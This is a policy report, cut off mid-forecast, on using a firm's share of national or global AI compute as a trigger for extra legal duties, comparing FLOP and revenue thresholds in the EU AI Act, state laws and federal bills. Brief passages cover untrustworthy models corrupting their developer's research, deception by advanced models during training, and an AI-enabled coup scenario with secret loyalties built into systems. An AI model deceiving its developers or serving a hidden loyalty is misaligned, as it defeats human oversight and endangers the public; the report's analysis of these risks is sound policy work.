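# Using a share of national or global compute as a regulatory trigger for large AI firms

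## The proposal and the thresholds now in use

A compute-share trigger would impose extra legal duties, such as independent safety audits, on any AI company that controls more than a set share of all AI computing capacity in the United States or the world. This section uses 5% as an illustration, but a legislature could choose 3% or 10%. Lawmakers regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, have so far mostly used absolute thresholds to decide which companies and models need closer oversight. Examples are the amount of arithmetic spent on training a model and a company's annual revenue. Under a share threshold, the capacity a company needs to cross it would rise and fall with the capacity of the whole industry. No law or bill found as of early December 2026 uses a compute-share trigger for AI developers.

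### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" means the computing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia sells most of these chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. The largest buyers install hundreds of thousands of them in data centers.

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. 10²⁵ FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that came out in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. If a training job achieves 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to perform 10²⁶.

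Companies use these chips mainly to train models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. One training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model afterwards, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per answer, but the total grows with every user and request. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a count of a company's chips does not show how much of their time goes into building new models.

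This gives two quantities that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model, and most existing AI laws count it. The compute stock is the number of AI chips installed at a given date, added up in a common unit. That unit is usually the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100, so that a chip with twice the capacity counts as two. A company's compute share is then a simple ratio:

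compute share = the company's compute ÷ the total compute of the country or the world

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country holds AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. A 5% threshold is then 1 million, and a company with 1.2 million, or 6%, exceeds it. If the country's total triples to 60 million, the threshold rises to 3 million. The same company with the same chips now holds 2%, and the rule no longer covers it. Whether the total is national or global also matters, since 6% of American compute is a smaller share of the world's.

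### What a trigger does

A regulatory trigger is the test that decides whether a legal duty applies to a company or a model. Publishing a detailed safety plan may be sensible for a company that builds the world's strongest models but a waste of effort for a university group, and the trigger separates the two. Lawmakers worry about danger, but nobody can measure it reliably before a model exists, so they use stand-ins. Training compute is a popular one because developers plan it in advance and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Revenue and spending are also used because they indicate which companies can afford to comply. All of these stand-ins put some harmless models above the threshold and leave some dangerous ones below it.

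Triggers also differ in whether they apply to a model, as FLOP thresholds do, or to a company. Regulation triggered by a company's revenue, spending or chips is called entity-based regulation. Several current laws and bills use a FLOP threshold to identify developers of frontier models and a monetary threshold to identify the large companies among them.

### The lines in force and under discussion

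As of early December 2026, these were the main triggers for frontier AI duties:

| Law or proposal | Status | Line for the model | Line for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
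| Illinois SB 315 | Law; most duties start January 2028 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | House bill, under revision | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over three years: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending ("large"); more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Over $100 million of training compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |
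| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Company proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP (draft bill) | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending (framework) |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not an introduced bill | None | Company value of $1 billion, for approval by Congress |

The European Union's threshold is the lowest of those in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider of any size must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

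The three American states chose a compute threshold ten times higher and added a test of company size. In the Illinois version, as described by the legal news site National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" once its annual gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $500 million. Large developers face the heaviest obligations, such as setting up anonymous channels for whistleblowers and including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in their public reports on new models. Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits. California and New York use the same two thresholds. Their laws take effect in January 2026 and January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Utah's HB 286 also had these thresholds,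 but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most detailed federal thresholds are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a risk-management framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the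 government, to assess whether their safety measures are adequate.

Under the bill, training compute includes the original run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt or improve a model). Revenue and spending figures cover the preceding 36 months, are recalculated on the first day of each month, and include those of the developer's affiliates. Development spending covers training, evaluation, security and similar work, but the definition does not mention the cost of serving customers. A company that bought chips mainly to run finished models could therefore have a very large compute stock but a much smaller figure for development spending.

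The financial thresholds changed during drafting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. In that draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to the "large" category. Like the state laws, the July bill has no revenue test for its bottom tier. It applies the $50 million threshold one tier up, alongside the new spending requirement.

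Two other federal proposals measure size in ways that the states do not. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill sets its compute threshold in dollars, and training must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour (an illustrative assumption), $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the chip's top speed. If the price halves, the same sum buys twice as much. The threshold in FLOP therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, without any action by Congress, but it does not follow the growth of the industry as a share threshold would.

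Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would bar AI companies valued at $1 billion or more from operating without the approval of Congress, while smaller companies would have to obtain a charter from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). This is the purest company-level trigger of the group because it has no model test. It is also the least finished, because the framework does not define "AI company".

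*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic suggested rules for developers of very large models who also have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion a year. The company later shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and the 10²⁵ FLOP figure comes from that draft.

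Whether these definitions join their tests with "and" or "or" affects which developers they cover. A developer that had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $2 billion a year on research, but sold nothing, would be an ordinary frontier developer in Illinois and avoid the heaviest duties, because it had no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it in the bottom tier, since the "large" category requires revenue as well as spending. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully, because spending alone is enough. Under a share threshold, coverage would depend only on how many chips the developer controlled.

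Conversely, a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers and rents out their capacity) could own a tenth of the world's AI chips and train no frontier models. None of the FLOP thresholds would apply to it. Whether a 5% share threshold would apply depends on how the rule defines an AI developer and on its attribution rule, which determines which company a chip's capacity counts toward.

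### The complaint about fixed lines

David Sacks, a technology investor who began advising the Trump White House on AI in 2025, criticized a fixed FLOP threshold in an October 2026 post on X. He asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the frontier, according to the text reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But he argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and that startups would suffer.

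The point about compute is hard to dispute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is below the compute used for a model more than three years old. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP is also no longer expensive. It takes about 7 million hours on an H100 at 40% of top speed, or about $17 million at the same assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Many startups have raised more than that. The same drift may happen at higher thresholds. According to the National Law Review, which has no stake in the dispute, the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers today, but its thresholds may reach more of them as computing costs fall and models grow.

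Crossing the FLOP threshold may not be enough to bring a startup under Anthropic's rules. It would not be enough under the June framework, which, according to Baker Botts, also requires the developer to have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. A company with a $17 million training run normally falls far short of both. If the draft bill kept those conditions, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for the near future, and the long-run worry is only that many more companies will one day cross the revenue or spending threshold. The objection is stronger against rules that use a FLOP threshold alone, such as the EU AI Act and the bottom tier of the state laws, although that tier sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes lighter duties.

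A share threshold directly addresses the complaint. Because shares add up to 100%, no more than 19 companies can each hold over 5%, however cheap computing becomes and however many startups train large models. In practice the number would be much smaller, since a few companies hold far more than 5%. The arithmetic cannot show whether the companies above the threshold are the ones that most need oversight.

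The FRONTIER Act would instead let a regulator change the thresholds. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least once every two years and could raise them by regulation to account for better algorithms, better chips and inflation. This would protect startups from outdated thresholds. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, however, the official could not lower the thresholds, even if better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute than before. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A threshold set as a share of total compute needs no such decision, because it moves whenever the total does.

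### Where a share of compute stands in law

None of the triggers above, whether in force or under discussion, uses a company's share of compute, though the coverage thresholds in the federal FRONTIER Act are not final. The original bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and Trahan has since been rewriting it. Trahan released a summary of the new version on November 19, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

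Two more bills appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The article focuses on the powers each bill would create and does not state how large a developer must be to be covered.

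Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Department's AI standards center could require companies to respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. Compute is the most obvious such input. The draft would thus let the government restrict how much compute a developer already covered by the law uses, whereas a compute-share trigger would use compute to decide which companies the law covers.

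A trigger based on compute share would require a different kind of definition from the existing ones, because a developer cannot work out its share from its own records and accounts alone. It can work out its training compute, revenue and spending that way, but its compute share also depends on how many chips everyone else has. Someone would have to estimate the total and publish it, and no AI law now in force in the EU or the three states relies on such a figure to decide whom it covers.

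## Why a company's control of compute might justify extra duties

Estimating a country's total compute would take a regulator time and money. The effort makes sense only if a company's compute is a good reason to treat it differently from other companies. There are two arguments that it is, and a supporter of a share threshold could accept either without the other.

The danger argument runs as follows:

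1. A company's capacity to create severe risks depends on all the compute it controls, including what it uses for experiments, for its own internal work and for running many copies of a model.
2. The training compute of a single model does not measure that capacity.
3. Extra duties should therefore depend on the company's total compute.

The power argument is different:

1. A large share of all compute gives a company leverage over its rivals, its customers and the state.
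2. A company with that much leverage should answer to the public for how it uses it.
3. Extra duties should therefore apply to any company whose share is large enough to give such leverage.

Only the argument about power is inherently about a company's share of compute. The argument about danger depends on how many chips the company has, since a million chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has ten million or a hundred million.

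### What the training compute of one model leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue in detail for regulating companies instead of models. Much of their argument responds to SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They accept that laws often have to use stand-ins for risk, but argue that training compute is a poor one and is getting worse.

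One problem with thresholds based on training compute is that training compute is hard to define. Developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, so a legislature must decide whether to include the compute that produced the text. It must also decide whether to count repeated work when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy, as often happens, and whether to count experimental techniques that didn't improve the model. If future models keep learning while customers use them, every operation they perform could arguably count as training. The hardest case is automated research, where a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor with compute below the threshold.

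Ball and Ramakrishnan think each of these questions has several defensible answers, that different states would choose different ones, and that companies would have an incentive to keep their models just under the threshold. Regulators might then audit training practices in detail, at considerable cost and without making anyone safer.

They also argue that FLOP thresholds already miss important models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Within months, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Such models also do better when they run for longer on each question, so part of their ability depends on compute used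 after training.

A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from GPT-4o and added reasoning training and longer thinking time. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

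Distillation creates another gap because a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", but rules usually count only the compute used to train the student. According to Epoch, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

How much this weakens a FLOP threshold depends on which compute the law counts. The FRONTIER Act's definition already includes reasoning training, and the EU AI Act's definition includes both that and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch reported that reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If so, a definition that includes it would capture large reasoning models better than Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, though it would still miss small models trained on the outputs of large ones.

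A legislature could also fix much of the o1-mini problem without measuring a company's total compute. Once a developer had trained one model above the FLOP threshold, its duties could cover everything it does, including its smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the difficulties of counting training operations.

### Experiments, internal use and copies

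Flaws in FLOP counts do not by themselves show that a company's other compute matters for risk. The amount of that compute is one relevant fact. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three developers spent on the final training runs for their released models. Most of their R&D compute spending went to other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

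| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Part that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before listing in Hong Kong. OpenAI's totals come from press reports, as Epoch AI explained when it first made the estimate. The MiniMax ratio is the least certain, because about 40% of the company's training total is a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model family, the ratio falls to about 12%. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending.

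Serving customers takes up much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs were still a tenth of R&D compute, they made up only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total that year.

Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending, down from 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that training, research and the company's own use of its models accounted for at least 66%.

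Most compute at these developers therefore goes to work that a count of one model's final training run would leave out. Some of that work is clearly connected to risk. Experiments are mostly harmless in themselves, but companies use them to find the methods that make their next models stronger. Internal use of models is connected to risk more directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. If a faulty or untrustworthy model does a growing part of its developer's research, it could damage later models before any outsider has seen it. A duty that starts at public release would come too late to prevent this.

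The number of copies a company can run at once also matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The number of copies depends on the company's chips, so its compute stock indicates how many it can run, which training compute cannot do.

Compute is also easy to move between uses. Anthropic, quoted in Tom's Hardware, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Such a company can switch chips from serving customers to a training run, or to a large team of research agents, without buying anything. This is a good reason to count a company's total compute and not just the part it currently uses for training. One exception is the capacity that cloud companies use to host a developer's models and sell them to their own customers.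 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control that capacity and so may be unable to use it for research.

Even an exact count of a company's chips would not fully measure what the company can do with them. Epoch's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported nearly twice as much agent work as before. Companies' shares of compute would still be a fair guide if they all gained equally, but a company with much better software than its competitors could do more than its share suggests.

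### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most fundamental objection to regulating models is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard an important training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a great deal about them.

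One argument for regulating frontier AI developers at the company level is that they are much more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't become riskier after sale when its maker changes something at headquarters. They supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make its products dangerous overnight. A frontier AI developer changes its models constantly, and a weakness in one system can spread to others. Company-level rules would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model, because a developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems.

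Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a legislature could use spending on compute instead. They expect a company-level threshold to need fewer updates than a FLOP threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

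Their trigger is an absolute amount of spending, so it avoids the need to estimate a national or global total. Some of their reasons would also support a compute-share trigger, which would likewise exempt small companies and cover a developer's conduct as a whole. But a company can lose a secret or hire a saboteur whether it has 50,000 chips or a million, so those examples support oversight of companies without showing that compute is the right way to choose them. Internal use and the ability to run many copies are better reasons for choosing compute.

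### Strong models from small holdings

A company's total compute may be a poor guide to the danger it poses, because a rough calculation suggests that a developer with far less than 5% of the world's AI compute can still train a frontier model. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so 5% is 1 million. If 1 million H100s could all work on one job at 40% of top speed, they would perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations of GPT-4's training in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ operations in just under three days. A developer willing to wait three months would need only about 32,000 H100s, or 0.16% of the 20 million, to reach 10²⁶.

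Epoch estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so it must have been a little under 7 million at the start of that year, which gives OpenAI roughly 6%. Epoch also cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2024. If both paid similar prices, Anthropic had between 2% and 3% of the world's stock. A 5% threshold based on world compute would have narrowly covered OpenAI and probably missed Anthropic, whose Claude models were already among the strongest available. A threshold based on American compute alone would have come closer to covering both.

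Developers further behind need even less compute, because they can learn from the leaders. Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute was about 4% of OpenAI's, according to Denain and Wu's figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cyber capabilities, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since 2025, so the comparison probably exaggerates how cheaply it reached that level. Still, Epoch's review of 2025 concluded that open models able to run on a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year.

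A company can learn from the leaders by copying their methods or training on their models' answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Any efficiency gain that reaches the public also lets a company with few chips build what previously required many.

Oversight of the largest companies would therefore apply to the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but others would reach some of those capabilities only months later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, such as deception by the most advanced models during training, and that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. If dangerous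 capabilities did spread quickly, a share threshold would be a poor replacement for rules on models. It would do less harm as an addition to those rules, because a developer below the 5% threshold would keep its ordinary duties and escape only the extra ones.

### Large holdings without frontier models

The opposite error is to impose safety duties on companies that own many chips but do little frontier research with them. According to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's compute to recommender systems, which pick posts and advertisements for each user. Google has put about half of its machine-learning compute into its cloud business, which rents capacity to others and runs Google's own models for business customers. Epoch estimates that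 the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute.

A 5% test alone could therefore impose model audits on a company that has no frontier model to audit. A law could avoid this by requiring both a large share of compute and some frontier development, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counts only spending on broadly capable models. But a regulator that watched only active frontier developers would start overseeing other large compute owners only after they had begun frontier work. Meta moved strongly toward frontier AI in late 2025, and the chips it already owned gave it a head start. For companies that hold large amounts of compute but do no frontier work, a duty to report major changes in how they use it would be more proportionate than a safety audit.

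### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize, but admit that it is a crude proxy for risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to mean more risk, but none of these links is perfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use training compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. The safety measures required of its developer would depend on the results, and the developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

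They credit training compute with six advantages as a filter. It tracks risk to some degree, is easy to measure, and is known or predictable before training begins. A developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model weaker. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model or its data. It also rises with cost, so a suitable threshold spares small developers. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure risk more directly, but they come too late to serve as a first filter.

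A company's total compute has several of the same advantages as training compute. Chips are physical objects that outsiders can count, they are in place before a training run starts, and they are expensive enough to separate large companies from small ones. But the total is a less reliable guide to the risk of any particular model, because that risk also depends on how the company divides its chips between research, customers and advertising. Heim and Koessler value ease of measurement in a filter, and a company's share of national or global compute is harder to measure than the compute used in a training run.

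They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. Epoch described growth in reasoning training a year later, which weakens both that reason and their claim that training compute is simple to calculate. Their conclusion holds up better than their method of counting, because a training threshold can still identify models that deserve a closer look, even if it is a poor measure of what those models can do.

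Heim and Koessler also point to a precedent for regulating hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters above a fixed capacity. The cluster rule applied to anyone who possessed such hardware, however they used it.

They also argue that, other things equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. They are more willing to let compute alone decide a company's duties when the threshold is so high that only a handful of rich companies exceed it. Their example is a rule requiring large cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. A 5% share would be that high, so a legislature could use it for the most expensive duties and keep a FLOP threshold to select models for basic scrutiny.

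### Leverage over rivals, customers and the state

The power argument applies whether or not a company's models are dangerous. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) states that one or a few companies monopolize compute at key points in the supply chain. Ownership of the installed chips is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

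Many developers rent computing power from their competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A supplier in this position could raise prices, delay new capacity or give its own models priority.

In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that these deals could affect other companies' access to computing resources, make it harder for the developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not identify a share of compute at which these effects might begin.

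Anthropic's contracts suggest that a supplier can have leverage with well below a dominant share of compute. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, a competing developer, is worth up to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, about twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then take back a large part of its competitor's capacity on that notice, although it would lose the income. Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or between 3% and 4% of the world's compute. It has expanded since, but its leverage over Anthropic comes from the size of the contract and the shortage of alternatives, neither of which would show up in a count of its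 chips.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that the military later adopts, or restrict the best capabilities in strategy, persuasion and cyberattack to a small group.

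A group that wanted to replace thousands of people with AI would need enough chips to run thousands of copies. Its ability to do this would also depend on how many of its chips were free and how capable its models were. A cloud provider with 15% of the world's chips, nearly all of them busy with customers' work, would be in a weaker position to attempt it than a developer with 5% and a secret model well ahead of all others. The remedies proposed for this scenario include audits for secret loyalties, access to the strongest systems for several independent parties, and government purchases from more than one supplier. None of these requires a legislature to know any company's share of compute.

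### Whether 5% is a dangerous share

AI compute is one resource, and companies often hold more than 5% of a single market without anyone thinking them dangerous. A 5% share of the whole economy would be far more unusual. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. If a seller with 5% of the world's compute refused to serve a customer, other companies would still hold the remaining 95%. The refusal would hurt most when spare capacity was scarce, as Anthropic says it has been, but a seller with 3% might then do nearly as much damage.

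A better defense of a 5% threshold is that regulators should act before a company becomes dominant. In 2025 OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute while the world's total tripled. A simple projection by Epoch, based on that difference, shows that two developers that start with a combined 20% and keep growing 33% faster than the industry would hold about 80% within five years. At the same relative pace, one company would need a little over seven years to go from 5% to 40%, and nearly five years from 10%. Even a 10% threshold would therefore leave time to prepare for ordinary market dominance. It would leave less room for error if AI progress allowed one company to pull ahead suddenly, but then the company's lead in capabilities would be a better warning than its share of compute.

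The arguments from danger and from market power call for different thresholds. Danger begins at a small fraction of 1% of compute, which is already enough to train a frontier model, and increases with the absolute amount of compute a developer can use, including what it rents. A threshold based on market power should be well above 5% and should count the chips a company owns and rents out, even if the company has never trained a frontier model. Safety audits would address the danger, while fair terms for customers and limits on favoring one's own models would address the market power.

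A legislature could still choose 5% as a convenient threshold for applying the most demanding safety duties to a few very large developers. The reason for choosing that number would be administrative, because it doesn't follow from either argument.

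## A share of the total compared with a fixed amount

The administrative argument for a 5% threshold is that it keeps the number of companies above it small without any change to the law. A fixed amount cannot do this for long in an industry whose total compute tripled in 2025. But under a share threshold, when total compute triples, so does the amount a company can hold before the extra duties begin. A supporter who worries about dangerous models has to explain why that is acceptable.

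### Three kinds of threshold

Thresholds differ in where their value comes from.

- A **fixed threshold** is a number written into the law, such as 10²⁶ FLOP for a model or 1 million H100-equivalents for a company. It stays the same until someone amends it.
- A **frontier-relative threshold** is a fraction of the largest training run so far. If the fraction is one tenth and the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵.
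- A **share threshold** is a fraction of all compute. A company exceeds a 5% threshold if its compute is more than 0.05 × total compute.

A share threshold therefore equals a specific number of chips on any given day. At the end of 2025, the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 5% threshold would have been 1 million. The threshold would have been about a third of that a year earlier, and it will be 3 million at the end of 2026 if the total triples again. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected slower growth of 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which would put the threshold at 5 million.

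Legislators can also raise a fixed threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a standard that is meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. In practice, these increases may not happen. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which tens of models were about to pass, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

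### The ceiling on the number of companies

At most 19 companies can each hold more than 5% of total compute, at most 33 can hold more than 3%, and at most nine can hold more than 10%. These limits apply only if the law counts every chip once. If it counted a rented chip for both its owner and its tenant, the shares could add up to 200%, and as many as 39 companies could exceed 5%. If the law counts chips only for their owners, the current limit is lower than 19, because five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. At most five more companies could each hold over 5% within the remaining 29%, so no more than ten owners can exceed the threshold.

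The company's compute and the total must also be measured on the same basis. The 20 million figure is for chips sold, but new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, which is 9% of the chips sold, and 11% of the chips running under the first estimate or 15% under the second. A law that divided chips in use by chips sold would understate every developer's share.

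### Forecasts for fixed and frontier-relative thresholds

Nobody has published a forecast of how many companies would exceed a compute-share threshold over time. The nearest evidence is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models would exceed fixed and frontier-relative thresholds by 2028.

Their data came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that, for example, are highly cited, cost over $1 million to train or have more than a million monthly users. They used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 that had estimates of training compute. They left out 2024 because the database was still incomplete for that year.

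The forecast has four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. Kumar and Manning assumed growth of about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of AI 2027's forecast of 3.4 times (the growth in chips multiplied by a rising rate of use) and the 6.3 times that they found in past training compute. The forecast gets three quarters of the weight, a choice they call subjective.
2. Set aside part of that compute for training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
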